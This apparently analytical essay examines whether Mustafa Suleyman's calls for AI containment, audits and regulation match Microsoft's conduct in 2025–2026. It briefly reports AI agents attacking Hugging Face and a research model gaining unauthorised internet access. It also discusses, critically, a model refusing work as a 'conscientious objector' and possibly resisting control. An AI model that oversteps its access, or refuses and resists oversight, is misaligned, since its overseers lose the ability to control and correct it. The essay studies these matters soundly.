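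Commentary on the launch of the superintelligence team was more sceptical than alarmed. Fortune (2025) called the industry's talk of superintelligence "better marketing than science", because no such system existed and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. If so, Suleyman was setting limits on something he might never be able to build. This objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that he is recklessly building superintelligence, and the pace of AI progress since then has made the objection less persuasive. *Microsoft ai humanist superintelligence*, a news report on the launch, mentioned his rejection of a race alongside Microsoft's growing competition with OpenAI, but did not call him a hypocrite.

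More broadly, Suleyman says his views have not changed since the book. On the main point this is fair, since he still argues that people must contain AI and that nobody yet knows how. But in 2023 he called the obsession with superintelligence a distraction, and he now leads a team named after it. He also thought then that an existential threat within a decade was a real possibility, but in September 2026 he told Herrera that Anthropic alignment head Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction was "not really a helpful frame".

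Suleyman insists that he hasn't changed his mind, though a change of mind would be the simplest explanation for what he now says about recursive self-improvement. If he said he had, none of this would matter much.

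## His case that builders should be allies of regulators

Microsoft alone decides whether it has kept to Suleyman's limits. He says this should change, and that companies building AI should open themselves to governments and outside experts. If Microsoft did that, the charge of contradiction would be much weaker, because he would be giving other people the means to stop him.

### The argument and where it came from

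Suleyman's statements since 2023 add up to an argument that builders should disclose what their models can do, accept audits and support rules, because a company that trains a model learns its capabilities long before anybody else. Legislators who lack that information may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. They can hire experts, but the experts need access to models that only the company holds. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman extended the duty of containment to "every commercial lab, every start up, every government".

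The same gap in knowledge is the argument's weak point, because a regulator who gets all the facts from companies is easy to mislead and to steer towards rules that suit them. The programme addresses this through third-party evaluation, since outside testers can check what a company reports about itself. Giving those testers access would therefore be better evidence of Suleyman's sincerity than any speech in favour of rules.

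He first made promises of this kind at Inflection. In July 2023, Inflection and Microsoft both made voluntary commitments to the White House, which nobody could enforce, including to test models before release, partly with independent experts. That October, in the Financial Times, he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and an investor in Inflection, proposed an international panel of experts on AI. They based the idea on the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. But climate scientists publish most of their evidence, while AI companies keep much of theirs private, so the panel would have depended on what the companies chose to share.

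By December 2025 he was asking for more. *Mustafa Suleyman Sets ‘Humanist Superintelligence’ Red Lines*, Particle.news' summary of his Bloomberg interview, lists transparency, independent audits and government involvement among his demands.

He became more specific in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 14 September Suleyman told Herrera that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Four days later he told CNBC that regulation is not a nasty word and that everything of value has gone through standards bodies that involve industry, the public and Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*).

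He had sounded different ten months earlier, in November 2025. Goldman and Kahn asked him then how his views fitted with those of David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI "czar", who was pushing for faster development and less regulation. "David's totally right, we should accelerate," Suleyman said, calling it critical for America and the West. But he added that developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us". The harms he had in mind included social manipulation and autonomous systems that act outside human intent.

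The qualification keeps him from flatly contradicting his support for rules. But the question was partly about regulation, and his published answer doesn't defend any. Companies could impose the constraints he mentioned on themselves. The incidents of 2026 may have convinced him that governments had to be involved, though he had already argued for that in *The Coming Wave*.

### The coordination proposal

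Two days before Suleyman spoke to Herrera, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development. It proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had hinted at a collaboration among the labs a day earlier.

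Suleyman said "Now's the time for coordination," but declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any pact. He also saw obstacles to embedding evaluators, since somebody would have to find a neutral third party, define what the work would involve, choose a starting date and settle the details with regulators. Bishop quotes Nadella as welcoming "deliberate pacing", but Constantin reported that Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal by 20 September.

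The company had good reason to hesitate, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break US antitrust law. AI executives had suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent, but President Trump had just called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated, so the government seemed unlikely to give it.

That reason soon weakened. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nadella attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed to it, but Microsoft did not sign, as *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported, and neither did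 Amazon.

The accord was one page long and had no penalties or timeline, so Microsoft's staying out of it is little evidence of how the company would treat a binding rule. Microsoft could just as easily have found the text too weak as too strict. The deadlines came later. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force expects developers to set up internal safety teams and third-party evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026, with independent committees to review their compliance due a month later. If these deadlines apply only to companies that signed the accord, Microsoft is exempt from the only part of it that comes close to what Suleyman asked for.

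In December Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The ten principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had invited the companies to two months earlier. They commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping people in control. LaCasse notes that nobody knows yet how binding they are. They are much like Microsoft's own draft code of conduct, so signing them probably required few concessions from the company.

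### The charge of self-interest

On the day of Suleyman's CNBC interview, four consumers filed an antitrust complaint in San Francisco against four AI companies. They alleged that the push to slow down was a "horizontal" agreement, meaning one among direct competitors, to restrain the improvement of products. A company that stops improving its product normally loses customers to rivals that keep improving theirs, but if all the leading companies slow down together, customers have no better product to switch to. On this theory, the companies would be using safety as a justification for protecting themselves from competition.

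Microsoft is not a defendant in the lawsuit, but Suleyman told CNBC that the industry's shift was responsible, and neither overly alarmist nor self-interested. As evidence, he said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman, Amodei and he himself had all come to the same view. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was a doubtful example because he had declined to join the coordination proposal that same week, citing liability and competition. Constantin found no indication that anyone had asked Suleyman about the lawsuit.

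Agreement among five executives wouldn't prove much about their motives, since all of them could profit from the same arrangement. But profiting wouldn't mean they were wrong about the danger. A slower pace might make AI safer and also save the companies a lot of money.

Microsoft's interest differs from that of the companies in the lawsuit. Suleyman says the company deliberately stays a few months behind the frontier while it works towards self-sufficiency. A slowdown among the leaders would help it catch up, as long as it could continue at its own pace. No critic named here accuses him of planning this, and Microsoft may simply have been following legal advice. But it means Suleyman loses nothing by praising a slowdown, though he would by joining one.

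His attack on Anthropic has raised a similar suspicion. In an essay published on 16 September, Suleyman argued that Anthropic was training its model, Claude, to expect that it might be conscious and deserve independent agency. He mainly criticised Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's behaviour. He thinks that Claude learns from it to talk as if it had an inner life, and that people then take this talk as evidence of one. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling this "an epistemic hall of mirrors". He also objected to a passage inviting Claude to refuse work as a "conscientious objector". He argued that a system that believes its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control.

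This is a real safety argument, and it doesn't depend on whether AI can be conscious, because a model could act on a false belief about its rights as easily as on a true one. Suleyman himself is sure that AI is not conscious. Anthropic had already given its reasons for taking the subject seriously in *Exploring model welfare*, which cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that AI systems might soon be conscious and might then deserve moral consideration. The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine human oversight, so a refusal is not meant to turn into resistance. Suleyman worries that training may not prevent that, and experiments on how models behave when people try to correct them would be a better guide than either company's documents.

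Suleyman's commercial position complicates the matter because Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, buys its models, and, by his own account in June, wants to "eliminate" what it pays for them. The next day he repeated his concerns in a podcast interview with Patel, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, whose full title adds that Anthropic is "making it worse". But he doesn't oppose Anthropic on everything. In November Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and accused rival chief executives of trading in slogans. Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

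### What Microsoft has done

Microsoft's record on legislation is mixed. In 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it asks makers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the US Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted the ban down. A company can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but Congress had no such law ready, so the ban would have removed rules without replacing them.

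Suleyman doesn't run Microsoft's lobbying, and the company's public position has since moved closer to his. On 13 October 2026 its president, Brad Smith, told reporters in Dublin that AI needed effective safety standards that the public trusts, and he urged companies and governments to hurry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates went further in December with an open letter asking Congress for a standalone AI regulator and compulsory safety disclosures. Gates was speaking for himself, but his proposal would be worth putting to Suleyman, since a regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer information.

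Microsoft signed a memorandum with Singapore in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reports that the two will work on tests for frontier models and exchange best practices. This is useful work, but an agreement to explore methods is much weaker than an outside tester's right to inspect a model and publish the results. In November the company announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Accenture, Mastercard and Volvo Cars (AiSeek, *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations*, 2026). These participants are customers and partners who want to document and check the AI they use, and regulators won't necessarily learn from that work what Microsoft's next model can do.

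Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and request delays. Outsiders may still doubt that an evaluator chosen by the company is neutral. But the obstacles Suleyman listed in September evidently didn't stop two of his rivals from starting within about two months.

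In the Bloomberg interview, according to Particle.news, Suleyman cited Microsoft's removal of Israeli defence work from its systems as an example of the company holding itself to account. The Guardian had reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services. To its credit, it was willing to enforce its terms against a government customer. But in May, after an earlier review, the company had said it found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists uncovered what Microsoft's own checks had not, so the case supports Suleyman's call for outside scrutiny more than it supports trust in Microsoft.

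Pausing is the most expensive way for a company to show restraint, and here too Microsoft's rivals have done more than it has. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced the decision. These are small steps. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

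Microsoft had made no such stop when Abhijith M B (2026) directly accused Suleyman of contradiction in *Really, really nervous*. Suleyman was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, he wrote, but Microsoft "hasn't hit the brakes" and was putting agents on people's Windows computers. Days later Suleyman told Axios that developers should "stop entirely" if they can't align a system. Amodei demands less and considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible", the International Business Times reported, yet it was his company that delayed a model. Suleyman could reply that a company a few months behind the frontier has less to pause, which may be true of training, but that is no reason to delay giving evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI now give them.
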